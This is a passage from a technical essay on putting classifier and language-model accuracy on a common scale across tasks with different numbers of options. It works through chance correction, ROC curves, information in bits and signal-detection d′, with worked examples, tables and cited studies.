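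Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, went much further. They took 30 Korean sentences with a spelling or spacing error and hid each one among 3 to 99 correct sentences. The model had to find the sentence with the error. They repeated this a thousand times for each sentence and list length, with a fresh draw of correct sentences each time. In the harder of their two conditions, these were the corrected scores:

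| Model | 4 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| A.X-4.0 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Every score falls on the longer lists, some of them drastically. Lee and Son conclude that short lists inflate a model's apparent competence. But a model that ranks sentences by how wrong they look would also miss the error more often among 100 sentences than among four, even if its competence on the short list were real. Under either explanation, k depends on the number of options as well as on the model and the items. With a hundred options, HyperCLOVAX-Think picked one of the first ten sentences far more often than the error appeared there, so part of the loss has to do with long lists themselves. Tests that padded short lists to the length of long ones suggest that the number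 of competing sentences matters more than the length of the text.

The chance of a lucky guess depends on how many of the options are plausible. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, grouped five reading-comprehension questions about the same passage, pooled their options into one list of twenty, and had models match each question with its answer. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The know-or-guess model predicts about 63%, so fewer lucky guesses explain only around 8 of the 24 points. The rest suggests that Qwen had been ruling out some of the original options without recognising the right one. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, within two points of its predicted score.

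Eltahir and colleagues also built an equally long control list, in which they replaced every wrong option with the correct answer to a question about another passage. Every language model did at least as well on this list as on the original four options. A question with twenty options can therefore be easier than one with four if most of the twenty are obviously wrong, even though its chance rate is five times lower.

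In both experiments, a model's accuracy after correcting for guessing was lower when the same questions had many plausible options than when they had few. This suggests the correction may still understate performance on tasks with many classes. In the running example, correcting for this too would widen the ten-class model's lead.

### Straight and curved ROC curves

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves provide another test. Most two-class classifiers give each input a score and answer "tumour", say, if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f. The ROC curve plots h against f for all possible thresholds. For a classifier that can only guess, h equals f, so its curve is the diagonal. The better the classifier, the further its curve rises above the diagonal.

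Under the know-or-guess model, the classifier recognises a share k of the items in each class and guesses "tumour" on a share g of the rest. Its hit rate is then h = k + (1 − k)g and its false-alarm rate is f = (1 − k)g, so h − f = k for any value of g. The ROC curve is therefore a straight line parallel to the diagonal and k above it.

Measured ROC curves usually bend, rising steeply from the bottom left corner and flattening towards the top right. Swets found this in perception and memory experiments, lie detection, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis. He worked out what kind of ROC curve each of ten common measures implies, and graded the measures by how well those curves fit the data. He gave a "D" to the six that imply straight or nearly straight lines, including accuracy, kappa and h − f. The other four, including d′, imply curves of a fixed shape and got a "C". He recommended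 the area under a fitted ROC curve, which allows the shape to vary, but gave it only a "B" because there might be room for improvement.

The practical risk is mistaking a badly placed threshold for lost information. In one of Swets's examples, h − f falls from about 0.8 to 0.4 along a single curve as the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Suppose a blur raises all of a classifier's scores by the same amount, so many more healthy samples cross the threshold. Chance-corrected accuracy could then halve, even though the classifier separates the two classes as well as before and a new threshold would restore the accuracy. The problem is small when the two kinds of error are about equally common both before and after the change.

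Language models show a similar pattern. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured how well four models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The ROC curves were almost perfectly straight when both axes were expressed in standard deviations, so they curve on ordinary axes. This is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because it concerns confidence in answers rather than the choice between classes.

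Psychologists still use the know-or-guess model. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* extends a version of it to explain how people recognise pairs of words, and *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* warns against judging such models by the shape of ROC curves alone. However, *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* reports that ROC curves measured in human vision hardly ever have the straight shape that the simplest version predicts.

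### Scores below zero

Under a worst-case attack, chance-corrected accuracy can become negative. A classifier that gets every item wrong scores the minimum, −1/(M − 1), which is −1 with two classes, −0.11 with ten and −0.001 with a thousand. The know-or-guess model doesn't hold for negative scores, because it interprets the score as the fraction of items the classifier knows, which can't be negative.

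The correction then has the opposite bias to raw accuracy. If an attack drove both models in the running example to zero accuracy, the two-class model would score −1 and the ten-class model −0.11, although both would be wrong every time. The correction also affects averages. CLIP's accuracy of 0.08% on the tissue images under attack becomes a corrected score of −0.998, which would lower an average over sixteen datasets by 0.06.

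Replacing negative scores with zero avoids this, but it introduces a small bias when accuracy is near chance. A guesser on a hundred two-class items would average 0.04 instead of zero, because its unlucky runs would no longer offset its lucky ones. Small negative scores are often bad luck. When an attack produces a negative score, reporting the raw accuracy next to the chance rate and saying that the model did worse than guessing is clearer.

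### What the correction is good for

Despite these problems, chance-corrected accuracy is useful because readers can calculate it from just a published accuracy and the number of classes, as long as the classes are equally frequent. It is a linear function of accuracy, so correcting an average gives the same result as averaging corrected scores, provided the number of classes is the same throughout. The correction also never changes the ranking of models on a single task.

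The corrected score requires no assumption about noise or knowledge if it is only used to describe how far a model is above chance. A corrected score of 0.40 means that the model's accuracy is 40% of the way from chance to 100%, however it reached its answers. This is enough to show that a model does no better than guessing, or to keep two-option questions from inflating an average.

Comparing damage across tasks also requires assuming that equal distances above chance reflect equal amounts of evidence. Without that assumption, we can't conclude that a fall from 0.90 to 0.40 with two classes is worse than a fall from 0.94 to 0.50 with ten. The know-or-guess model would justify the assumption, but the experiments with longer lists of options are evidence against the model. Swets argues that "there is no model-free approach" to such data, because every measure treats some combinations of hits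 and false alarms as equally good.

### Counting bits

Another way to put tasks with different numbers of classes on one scale is to count how much information an answer gives about the true class. Researchers who build brain-computer interfaces, which let people select letters or commands through their brain activity, use this formula for the bits of information per answer:

B = log₂ M + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(M − 1)).

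The score is the number of bits by which a classifier's answer reduces uncertainty about the class. Before the answer, all M classes are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ M bits. After it, the named class is right with probability P, the classifier's accuracy, and each of the other M − 1 classes has an equal share of the remaining 1 − P. A classifier that guesses at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores log₂ M, which is 1 bit for two classes and 3.32 bits for ten.

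In the running example, the two-class model falls from 0.71 to 0.12 bits and the ten-class model from 2.88 to 0.90. The ten-class model loses more bits, 1.97 against 0.59, but keeps a larger share, 31% against 17%. The ten-class model is therefore more robust by this measure, as it is by chance-corrected accuracy, but both shares are much lower than the chance-corrected figures because bits are not a linear function of accuracy. With two classes, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% loses 0.18 bits, while a fall from 55% to 50% loses less than 0.01.

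The formula fails under strong attacks. CLIP's 52.02% accuracy on clean tissue images scores about 0.001 bits, but its 0.08% accuracy on attacked images scores 0.99 bits. The second score is high because reversing the answers of a two-class model that is nearly always wrong makes them nearly always right. But users do not know which images an attacker has altered, so they cannot use this information.

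The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the assumption matters only for the ten-class model. Suppose its ten classes form five pairs of lookalikes, and it confuses classes only within a pair. At 55% accuracy, its answers would carry 2.33 bits rather than the 0.90 given by the formula. If the classes are equally frequent, the formula gives the least information possible at a given accuracy, so it tends to understate what models with many classes can still distinguish.

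A researcher who has the full table of true classes and answers can calculate the information directly, without assuming that errors are spread evenly. With ten classes, that table has a hundred cells, and in a small test set, chance patterns in the cells look like information. Cacioli corrected for the same problem when measuring the information in a model's confidence. He shuffled the data 2,000 times to destroy any real connection, calculated how much information seemed to remain, and subtracted that from his estimate.

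## d′ for tasks with any number of classes

Unlike the know-or-guess model, signal detection theory allows for weak evidence. It grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s and assumes that a classifier has some noisy evidence about every item. Its measure d′ is the distance between the average evidence for the true class and for a wrong one, in standard deviations of the noise. A single value of d′ predicts a different accuracy for each number of options, so we can convert accuracies from different tasks to d′ and compare them on one scale.

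### Evidence and threshold

A program that looks for fractures in X-rays might compute a single number from each image, the evidence for a fracture. This number varies among healthy images because the angle, the exposure and the bones themselves differ. Suppose that it follows a normal distribution over healthy images, and another with the same standard deviation but a higher mean over images with fractures. If we set the healthy mean to zero and use the standard deviation as the unit, d′ is the mean evidence in images with fractures.

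The program reports a fracture if the evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of the fracture curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the healthy curve above it. To turn these shares back into distances we need the function z(p), which is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For instance, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The threshold lies −z(F) above the healthy average, and the fracture average lies z(H) above the threshold. Adding the two distances gives

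d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 0.5. The hit rate is 93.32% and the false-alarm rate 30.85%. Their z values are 1.5 and −0.5, and the difference is 2, as it should be. Moving the threshold changes every other score (the accuracies assume equally frequent classes):

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | H − F | d′ |
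|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 81% | 0.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 0.68 | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 74% | 0.48 | 2 |

The distance between the curves is the program's sensitivity, and the position of the threshold is its response bias. Accuracy depends on both. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example from medicine. In 1949 Garland told American radiologists that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that this was partly because they used different thresholds. Radiologists who see equally well can still disagree about how much evidence a diagnosis needs.

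### One true class against M − 1 rivals

With M classes, suppose that the classifier has a separate amount of evidence for each class and picks the class with the most. The evidence for each wrong class is a random draw from a bell curve around 0, and the evidence for the true class is a draw from a bell curve around d′. All curves have a standard deviation of 1. The answer is right if the true class's draw exceeds all M − 1 others, which happens with probability

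P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx,

where the integral runs over all values of x.

The first factor, φ(x − d′), is the height of the true class's bell curve at x, so it measures how likely the true class is to have evidence x. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, which is the probability that a given wrong class has less evidence than x. Raising it to the power M − 1 gives the probability that all the wrong classes have less, if their draws are independent. The integral adds up the products over all possible values of the true class's evidence.

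If d′ is 0, the true class is just one of M identical draws and the integral equals 1/M. The chance rate therefore follows from the model, and nobody has to subtract it. If M is 2, the integral simplifies to Φ(d′/√2), because the difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of √2. These are the accuracies for three values of d′:

| d′ | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options | 1,000 options |
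|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 70% | 51% | 5% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% | 90% | 41% |

An approximation in Green and Dai (1991), *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, shows why accuracy falls along each row. The true class only has to beat its strongest rival, and the strongest of many draws is also roughly normal. Accuracy is therefore close to Φ((d′ − m)/s), where m is approximately the average of the strongest rival and s is approximately the standard deviation of its difference from the true class. As the number of options grows, m rises from 0 with two options to 0.84 with four, 2.50 with a hundred and 3.24 with a thousand. A true class with an average of 1.5 therefore usually beats a single rival but is usually well behind the strongest of 999. The approximation is within a quarter of a percentage point in every case that Green and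 Dai tabulate.

For M above 2, no simple formula gives d′ from accuracy. But accuracy always rises with d′, so a computer can try values until the integral matches the observed accuracy. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, did this for every whole percentage from 1 to 99 and for numbers of options from 2 to 1,000. Psychologists had relied on a table by Elliott that was less precise than it looked. For 70% correct with four options, its stated tolerance allowed any d′ from 1.42 to 1.57. Green and Dai repeated Hacker and Ratcliff's calculation with other software and found few discrepancies, none larger than 0.01. Knoblauch, in *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, documents an R function that does the search for any accuracy and number of options.

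Shortcuts need some care. Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, offers one based on log-odds and another based on the bell curve. The second is

d′ ≈ A + B z(P), with A = [−4 + √(16 + 25 ln(M − 1))]/3 and B = √([ln(M − 1) + 2]/[ln(M − 1) + 1]).

It is exact for two options and within 0.06 of the table for the other numbers of options when d′ is at most 3. The log-odds version can be off by 0.45 with two options, and its errors are largest at high accuracy, where clean accuracies usually lie.

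### The running example in units of d′

Looking up the four accuracies of the running example gives these values (the losses and shares use unrounded figures where available):

| Task | Clean d′ | Robust d′ | Loss | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 2.33 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 32% |
| Ten classes | 3.42 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 47% |

Under the altered inputs, the ten-class model has more than twice the d′ of the two-class model, although its accuracy is 15 points lower. The ten-class model loses more d′ than the two-class model but keeps a larger share of its original d′. This is possible because it started with a higher d′, since 95% accuracy requires much stronger evidence with ten classes than with two.

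Whether to summarize a drop in d′ as a difference or a ratio depends on how the change affects the evidence. In a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, random pixel noise leaves the average evidence unchanged and widens the bell curves. If the added variance is v times the original variance, d′ is divided by √(1 + v), whatever its starting value, so the ratio measures the damage. If the change acts this way, the noise in the evidence grew 3.1-fold for the two-class model and 2.1-fold for the ten-class model.

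Suppose a worst-case attacker may change each pixel by a fixed amount. Against a two-class classifier that simply adds up pixels, the attack lowers the true class's lead by the same amount on every image, as long as no pixel is already at its limit. The averages of the two score distributions move closer together while their widths stay the same, so the difference in d′ is a better measure than the ratio. Using a ratio for random noise and a difference for attacks is a reasonable default, although real networks do not simply add up pixels, and a blur can both weaken the evidence and make it noisier.

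The ratio is also meaningless when d′ is close to zero or negative. Under attack, CLIP's d′ on the tissue images falls from 0.07 to −4.46. The loss of 4.5 is interpretable, but the ratio gives a nonsensical "share kept" of −62. A negative d′ means that the attacked images contain more evidence for the wrong class than for the right one, whereas a negative score under the know-or-guess model has no clear meaning.

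A researcher who can choose the models can avoid the dispute by matching them on clean d′ instead of clean accuracy. A ten-class model with a clean d′ of 2.33 would have a clean accuracy of about 77%. If both models start from the same d′, the one that loses less d′ also keeps a larger share of it.

Sometimes the difference and the ratio agree without any matching. In Bunzel's averages for models trained to withstand attacks, d′ falls from 2.83 to 1.57 with ten classes and from 2.97 to 1.99 with a hundred. The hundred-class models lose less d′ (0.97 against 1.26) and keep a larger share of it (67% against 56%). Raw and chance-corrected retention ratios, however, both favoured the ten-class models. The conversion is rough because it treats each group of models as a single model with the group's average accuracy and treats attacks as noise. But it shows that correcting for guessing and converting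 to d′ can lead to opposite conclusions even where chance rates are low.

### Pairwise accuracy

Few readers have a feel for a d′ of 1.62, but d′ can be converted to a percentage called pairwise accuracy, the probability that the true class has more evidence than one randomly chosen wrong class. Under the model behind d′, pairwise accuracy equals Φ(d′/√2) for any number of classes. For a two-class task, it is the same as ordinary accuracy. The two-class model falls from 95% to 70% in pairwise accuracy, and the ten-class model falls from 99.2% to 87.4%.

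Conversely, if the two-class model had ten options and the same d′, its accuracy would fall from about 77% before the change to 26% after it, while the actual ten-class model falls from 95% to 55%. Whether we compare them with two options or ten, the ten-class model is more accurate both before and after the change, and loses fewer points.

Even on a common scale, which model looks more robust depends on how the damage is measured. The two-class model loses 25 points of pairwise accuracy, while the ten-class model loses only 12. But the ten-class model looks more fragile when measured by relative growth in pairwise error, which rises sixteenfold, from 0.8% to 12.6%, compared with sixfold for the two-class model, from 5% to 30%. Pairwise accuracy is better suited to reporting how well each model tells classes apart under given conditions than to summarizing the change between two conditions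 in one number.

If the classifier's scores for all classes are available, a researcher can compute pairwise accuracy directly as the share of wrong classes that score below the true class, averaged over items. This doesn't require assuming normal distributions. Landy shows in *Signal Detection Theory* that, for a single-threshold task, the probability of a signal value exceeding a noise value equals the area under the ROC curve, and the proof holds for distributions of any shape.

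### Two conventions for two classes

The same two-class classifier can have two different values of d′, depending on the formula used. Suppose it gets 70% of the items in each class right. Then the hit rate H is 0.70, the false-alarm rate F is 0.30, and z(H) − z(F) equals 2z(0.70), or 1.05. The formula for M options, with M = 2, gives √2 z(0.70), or 0.74.

The two formulas differ because they describe different experiments. In a yes/no task, an observer sees one stimulus, such as a noisy picture that may contain a face, and compares one measurement with a threshold. In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the observer sees two pictures, one of which contains the face, and picks the more face-like one. This takes two measurements, each with its own noise. If a single measurement has a d′ of 1.5, an unbiased observer is right 77% of the time in the yes/no task and 86% of the time in the forced-choice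 task. The extra measurement multiplies the effective d′ by √2, as Landy derives from the geometry of the two bell curves.

Either convention is sound if a researcher uses it throughout. Using the yes/no formula for the two-class task and the M-option formula for the ten-class task is a mistake, but an easy one to make, because textbooks usually introduce the yes/no formula first and Knoblauch's documentation lists it alongside the M-option function. In the running example, the two-class model would then appear to fall from 3.29 to 1.05, a loss of 2.24. This is larger than the ten-class model's loss of 1.80, so the comparison of losses would be reversed. The two-class model would still keep 32% of its d′, because the factor of √2 cancels.

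Using the M-option formula for every task keeps the arithmetic consistent, but the formula assumes that a classifier gathers independent evidence for each class, and it may not. A classifier sees one image and may in effect contain a single detector. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs could learn only what cats look like and call everything else a dog. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in experiments on attention. A subject who can see a stimulus only at the first of two locations can still answer "second location" whenever the first looks empty, so those correct answers are not evidence that the subject can see a stimulus at the second location.

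Accuracy alone cannot show whether the two-class model relies on a single detector. If it did, its loss would be 2.24 in units of that detector's noise. A ten-class model can treat at most one class as the default, so it needs evidence for at least nine. Comparing losses between two and ten classes therefore requires an assumption about how the two-class model works. Comparing shares does not require this assumption, which is a good reason to prefer the share for noise and blur.

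The chance rate alone doesn't determine the formula either. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2025) covers ten ways of testing whether people can taste or smell a difference between foods, each with its own relation between answers and d′. With three samples, a taster may have to name the strongest one or the odd one out, and guessing succeeds a third of the time in both cases. But a d′ of 1 gives about 63% correct answers when tasters look for the strongest sample and only about 42% when they look for the odd one, because finding the odd one involves comparing all the samples with each other.

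### Curves of unequal width

The formulas assume that the evidence is equally variable for true and wrong classes. This assumption is often wrong for human vision when the task is to detect something. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, analysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a visual target was present. The standard deviation of the evidence was about 1.5 times as large when the target was present as when it was absent. A likely cause is that nerve cells fire more variably when they fire more.

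When the two distributions have unequal widths, d′ depends on the threshold again. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 without a target, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 with one. Two observers have this same evidence but use different thresholds. The one with a strict threshold of 2 has 37% hits and 2% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.67. The one with a lax threshold of 0 has 84% hits and 50% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.00.

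The usual remedy is dₐ, which divides the distance between the averages by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. In the example it is 1.18 for both observers. Across the 11 datasets, d′ averaged 1.85, while dₐ averaged 1.36 when Miyoshi and colleagues estimated the widths from response times and 1.43 when they used confidence ratings. The gap between d′ and dₐ was larger for people with stricter thresholds. Unequal widths may not explain the whole gap, because dₐ is also lowered when response times and confidence ratings contain less information than the standard model predicts, as they do here. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, recommend replacing d′ with dₐ in research on recognition memory.

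Miyoshi and colleagues warn in particular against using d′ to compare detection with discrimination. In a discrimination task, such as judging whether dots move up or down, neither answer stands for the absence of something, so equal widths are more plausible. Many comparisons of classifiers mix the two kinds of task, for example by comparing tumour detection with telling ten kinds of object apart. If the two-class model in the running example were a detector whose d′ was 36% too high both before and after the change, its true loss would be about 1.2 instead of 1.58, but the share of d′ kept would be the same.

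Researchers can't apply the human figures to neural networks, but they can check the widths more easily in a network than in a person. If a network gives each image a score, they can compute the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F at every threshold from one test run. Plotting z(H) against z(F) should give a straight line with a slope of 1 if the widths are equal. If the curves are normal but differ in width, the line is still straight, and its slope is the standard deviation of the scores without the target divided by the standard deviation with it.

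### Bias towards some answers

The M-option formula also assumes that the classifier favours no class. Consider a two-class model with 95% accuracy, and suppose a blur adds the same amount of evidence for "cat" to every picture. The model might then get 99.98% of the cats right and 40% of the dogs. Its accuracy would be 70%, and the M-option formula would give a d′ of 0.74. But the model has lost no sensitivity, because the yes/no formula, with a hit rate of 0.9998 and a false-alarm rate of 0.60, gives 3.29, the same as before the blur. Dividing by √2 converts this to 2.33 on the M-option scale.

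For two-class tasks, calculating d′ from the hit and false-alarm rates and dividing by √2 is therefore better than starting from overall accuracy. This works as long as the two classes' distributions have equal widths.

With more classes, a single pair of rates is not enough. For tasks in which a stimulus appears at one of several locations or not at all, Sridharan and colleagues developed a model with a sensitivity and a threshold for each location. In the model, the subject chooses the location where the evidence exceeds its threshold by the most, and makes no response if no location's evidence exceeds its threshold. A computer can estimate the sensitivities and thresholds from the table of stimuli and responses, and the researchers prove that only one set of values fits a given set of response probabilities. In their simulations, leaving out bias made the sensitivity estimates systematically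 wrong.

An ordinary classifier always gives an answer, so its task is forced-choice, which Sridharan and colleagues treat as a special case of their model. Answers can still be biased in a forced-choice task. Landy notes that people who have to say which of two intervals contained a stimulus often prefer one interval. The language models that picked the first option on *MuseBench* twice as often as it was right showed a similar bias. Anyone comparing robustness should at least check how often a model gives each answer before and after the change. If the blur has made one answer much more common, a d′ calculated from accuracy alone will overstate the loss of sensitivity.

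### Rivals that resemble each other

Real class lists violate the independence assumption more obviously than any other, but some violations don't matter. If a dark photograph lowers the evidence for all classes equally, the drop cancels when the classifier compares the classes. The formula still holds, with d′ measured in units of the noise that the classes do not share.

Lookalikes are a more serious problem. For the ten-class model with five pairs of lookalikes, at 55% accuracy, the formula gives a d′ of 1.62 and a pairwise accuracy of 87%. In fact, the model does little better than chance at telling the correct class from its lookalike, with a d′ of 0.18, and always scores the correct class above the other eight. Its pairwise accuracy, averaged over all nine incorrect classes, is 95%. The d′ of 1.62 describes neither kind of comparison. A table of confusions between classes would reveal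 the pattern, and counting pairwise accuracy from the scores would give the correct average.

Attacks make d′ hard to interpret for a related reason. An accuracy of 1% corresponds to a d′ of −3.29 with two classes, −1.18 with ten and +0.80 with a thousand. With ten classes, a negative d′ means the true class has less evidence, on average, than each of the other nine. But an attacker only has to raise one class above the true class, and can choose whichever is closest, so the same low accuracy could leave the true class in second place on nearly every image. Below chance, d′ with more than two classes therefore only re-expresses accuracy and should not be treated as an estimate of the evidence.

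### Items of unequal difficulty

A single d′ summarizes the whole test set, although a blur may affect some images much more than others. Suppose that in a two-class task, accuracy under blur is 95% on half of the images and 45% on the other half. The overall accuracy of 70% gives a d′ of 0.74, but the d′ values for the two halves are 2.33 and −0.18, which average 1.07. In a ten-class task with accuracies of 95% and 15% on the two halves, the overall accuracy of 55% gives a d′ of 1.62, while the average of the halves' d′ values is 1.85.

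The two models would then keep 46% and 54% of their d′, instead of 32% and 47%. The ten-class model still keeps a larger share, but by a much smaller margin. Chance-corrected accuracy doesn't have this problem because it is linear. With d′, a researcher should convert the results for each type and severity of corruption separately before averaging them.

### Sampling error

A test set gives only an estimate of accuracy, and the conversion to d′ magnifies the error. With n items, the standard error of an accuracy P is √(P(1 − P)/n). Multiplying it by the slope of d′ against P gives the approximate standard error of d′. For two classes the slope is √2/φ(z(P)), and for other numbers of options we can read it off neighbouring entries in Hacker and Ratcliff's table. For 1,000 items:

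| Task | Accuracy | Standard error of accuracy | Slope | Standard error of d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 95% | 0.7 points | 13.7 | 0.09 |
| Two classes | 70% | 1.4 points | 4.1 | 0.06 |
| Ten classes | 95% | 0.7 points | about 12 | 0.08 |
| Ten classes | 55% | 1.6 points | about 3 | 0.05 |

Accuracy is estimated more precisely near 95% than near 70%, but d′ is estimated less precisely, because it rises more steeply with accuracy near 95%. When an attack lowers a model's accuracy from about 95% to about 70%, most of the uncertainty in the drop in d′ therefore comes from the clean score. Adding clean test items reduces that uncertainty more than adding attacked ones, and clean items are usually easy to get.

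If the clean and altered items are separate samples, the standard errors of the two losses are about 0.11 and 0.09, and the 0.22 gap between the losses has a standard error of about 0.15. A thousand items per condition are therefore too few to show that the two-class model loses less. It would take nearly 2,000 for the gap to reach two standard errors. The gap between the shares kept is 15 points, with a standard error of about 3, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it. Testing the same items before and after the change usually makes the standard errors smaller, because an unusually easy sample raises both scores.

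Failing to find a difference does not prove that two models are equally robust. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* recommends an equivalence test instead. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would not matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. If that limit were half a unit of d′, the two losses in the running example would count as equivalent at the usual 5% level, even with 1,000 items per condition. The user of the classifier has to judge whether half a unit is negligible, given that it equals about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a two-class task when accuracy is near 70%.

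### Scores of 0% and 100%

A perfect score makes d′ infinite, and a score of 0% makes it negative infinity, because no finite distance between two bell curves removes all overlap. Such scores usually mean only that the test set was too small to include a rare error or success. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared two common remedies. One changes only extreme proportions, replacing 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials used to compute the proportion. The other, the log-linear rule, adds half a trial to every count, whether or not any score is extreme. In Landy's example of 47 hits and 21 false alarms out of 60 trials each, the log-linear rule lowers d′ only slightly, from 1.17 to 1.15.

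Hautus simulated thousands of yes/no experiments with a known d′. The log-linear rule was usually closer to the true d′ and always underestimated it, while the first rule could overestimate or underestimate it. Neither was reliable when the threshold was extreme. For example, the first rule gave an average of 0.56 when the true d′ was 1, there were 100 trials, and the threshold was so lax that 95% of noise trials produced a "yes". *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'* (Chen, Daly and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that the number of trials and the difficulty of the task also distorted the estimate.

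For classifiers, the most important consequence is that a corrected perfect score mainly reflects the size of the test set. With two classes and either rule, 100% correct becomes a d′ of about 3.6 on 100 items, 4.7 on 1,000 and 5.5 on 10,000. Two models with perfect scores on clean sets of 100 and 10,000 items would therefore differ by nearly two units because of set size alone. When a score is at or near 0% or 100%, it is better to give an upper or lower limit for d′, or to test at a strength of blur or attack where both models get some answers right and some wrong.

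## Whether d′ stays constant when only the number of options changes

A scale for comparing tasks should give the same value when only the number of options changes. Accuracy doesn't, and neither did chance-corrected accuracy when Lee and Son lengthened their lists from four sentences to a hundred. Hearing researchers ran the first experiments on whether d′ stays constant.

### Words in noise

Miller, Heise and Lichten (1951) played words to listeners through noise and varied how many different words could occur. With two possible words, listeners identified 50% of the words played, after correction for guessing, at a signal-to-noise ratio of −14 decibels. With 256 possible words, they needed −4 decibels for the same score, or ten times the speech power relative to the noise. Under the know-or-guess model, listeners would reach 50% at the same ratio with both vocabularies.

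A constant d′ fits these two results better. A score of 50% after correction for guessing corresponds to 75% correct with two words (d′ = 0.95) and just over 50% correct with 256 words (d′ = 2.82). If d′ depends only on the noise level, it must triple when the speech becomes ten times as powerful. An ideal detector that knows what sound to expect would come close to this, because its d′ grows with the square root of the power, and the square root of ten is 3.2. The check is rough because it uses only the two ends of the range and real listeners are not ideal detectors.

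Green and Birdsall asked whether a single d′ at each noise level could account for the results with every vocabulary. Meyer and Bilger (1997) tested a similar question directly in *Effect of Set Size and Method on Speech Reception Thresholds in Noise*. Twelve young women with normal hearing identified words from sets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 in loud white noise. The researchers measured each listener's threshold, the signal-to-noise ratio at which she could just follow the words. The threshold depended on set size when they defined it by a fixed percentage correct (p = 0.031), but not when they defined it as the ratio that gives a d′ of 1.

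A d′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct with two words, 55% with four, 39% with eight and 26% with sixteen, so the second definition allows for a large fall in accuracy as the number of words grows. The result supports a constant d′, but a small drift could easily go undetected with only twelve listeners, and sixteen words is few compared with the number of classes in image classification.

Other hearing researchers have varied set size to compare listeners at the same signal-to-noise ratio. People understand speech better when the noise has brief quiet dips than when it is steady, but the size of the benefit depends on the ratio. Listeners with impaired hearing usually need a higher ratio to reach a given score, so a comparison at equal scores confuses the effect of their hearing with the effect of the ratio. *Controlling signal-to-noise ratio effects in the measurement of speech intelligibility*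 (2011) describes a standardised test that gives struggling listeners fewer possible answers, so that they can reach the same score as other listeners at the same ratio. Such comparisons suggest that people with hearing loss may still be able to listen in the dips.

### Adding classes at random

Vocabulary experiments can only show that d′ held steady for certain words and listeners. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, prove a more general result about how accuracy depends on the number of classes. It needs two main assumptions:

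- The classes in the test are a random sample from a larger population of classes, as the people in a face-recognition test might be.
- The classifier scores each class separately, so adding a class to the list leaves the other scores unchanged.

Take one test item, and let U be the probability that its true class outscores a wrong class drawn at random from the population. A list of M classes contains M − 1 such wrong classes. For this item their scores are independent draws, so the true class beats all of them with probability U^(M−1). Averaging over items gives

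expected accuracy with M classes = E[U^(M−1)],

where E stands for the average. In statistical language, accuracy is the (M − 1)th moment of the distribution of U. With two classes it is simply the average of U, which is pairwise accuracy.

The d′ formula follows if the evidence is normally distributed. If the true class has evidence x, a random wrong class has less evidence with probability U = Φ(x). Averaging Φ(x)^(M−1) over a normal distribution of x centred on d′ gives the integral for M options.

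The know-or-guess model is another special case. If the classifier knows an item, U is 1. If it has no information, the true class is equally likely to hold any rank among its rivals, so U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of U^(M−1) is 1/M. Chance-corrected accuracy and d′ therefore differ only in the assumed distribution of U.

That difference has large consequences. These three classifiers are all right 90% of the time with two classes:

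| Distribution of U | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| U is 0.9 for every item | 90% | 39% | 0% |
| Normal evidence, d′ = 1.81 | 90% | 61% | 9% |
| Knows 80% of items, guesses on the rest | 90% | 82% | 80% |

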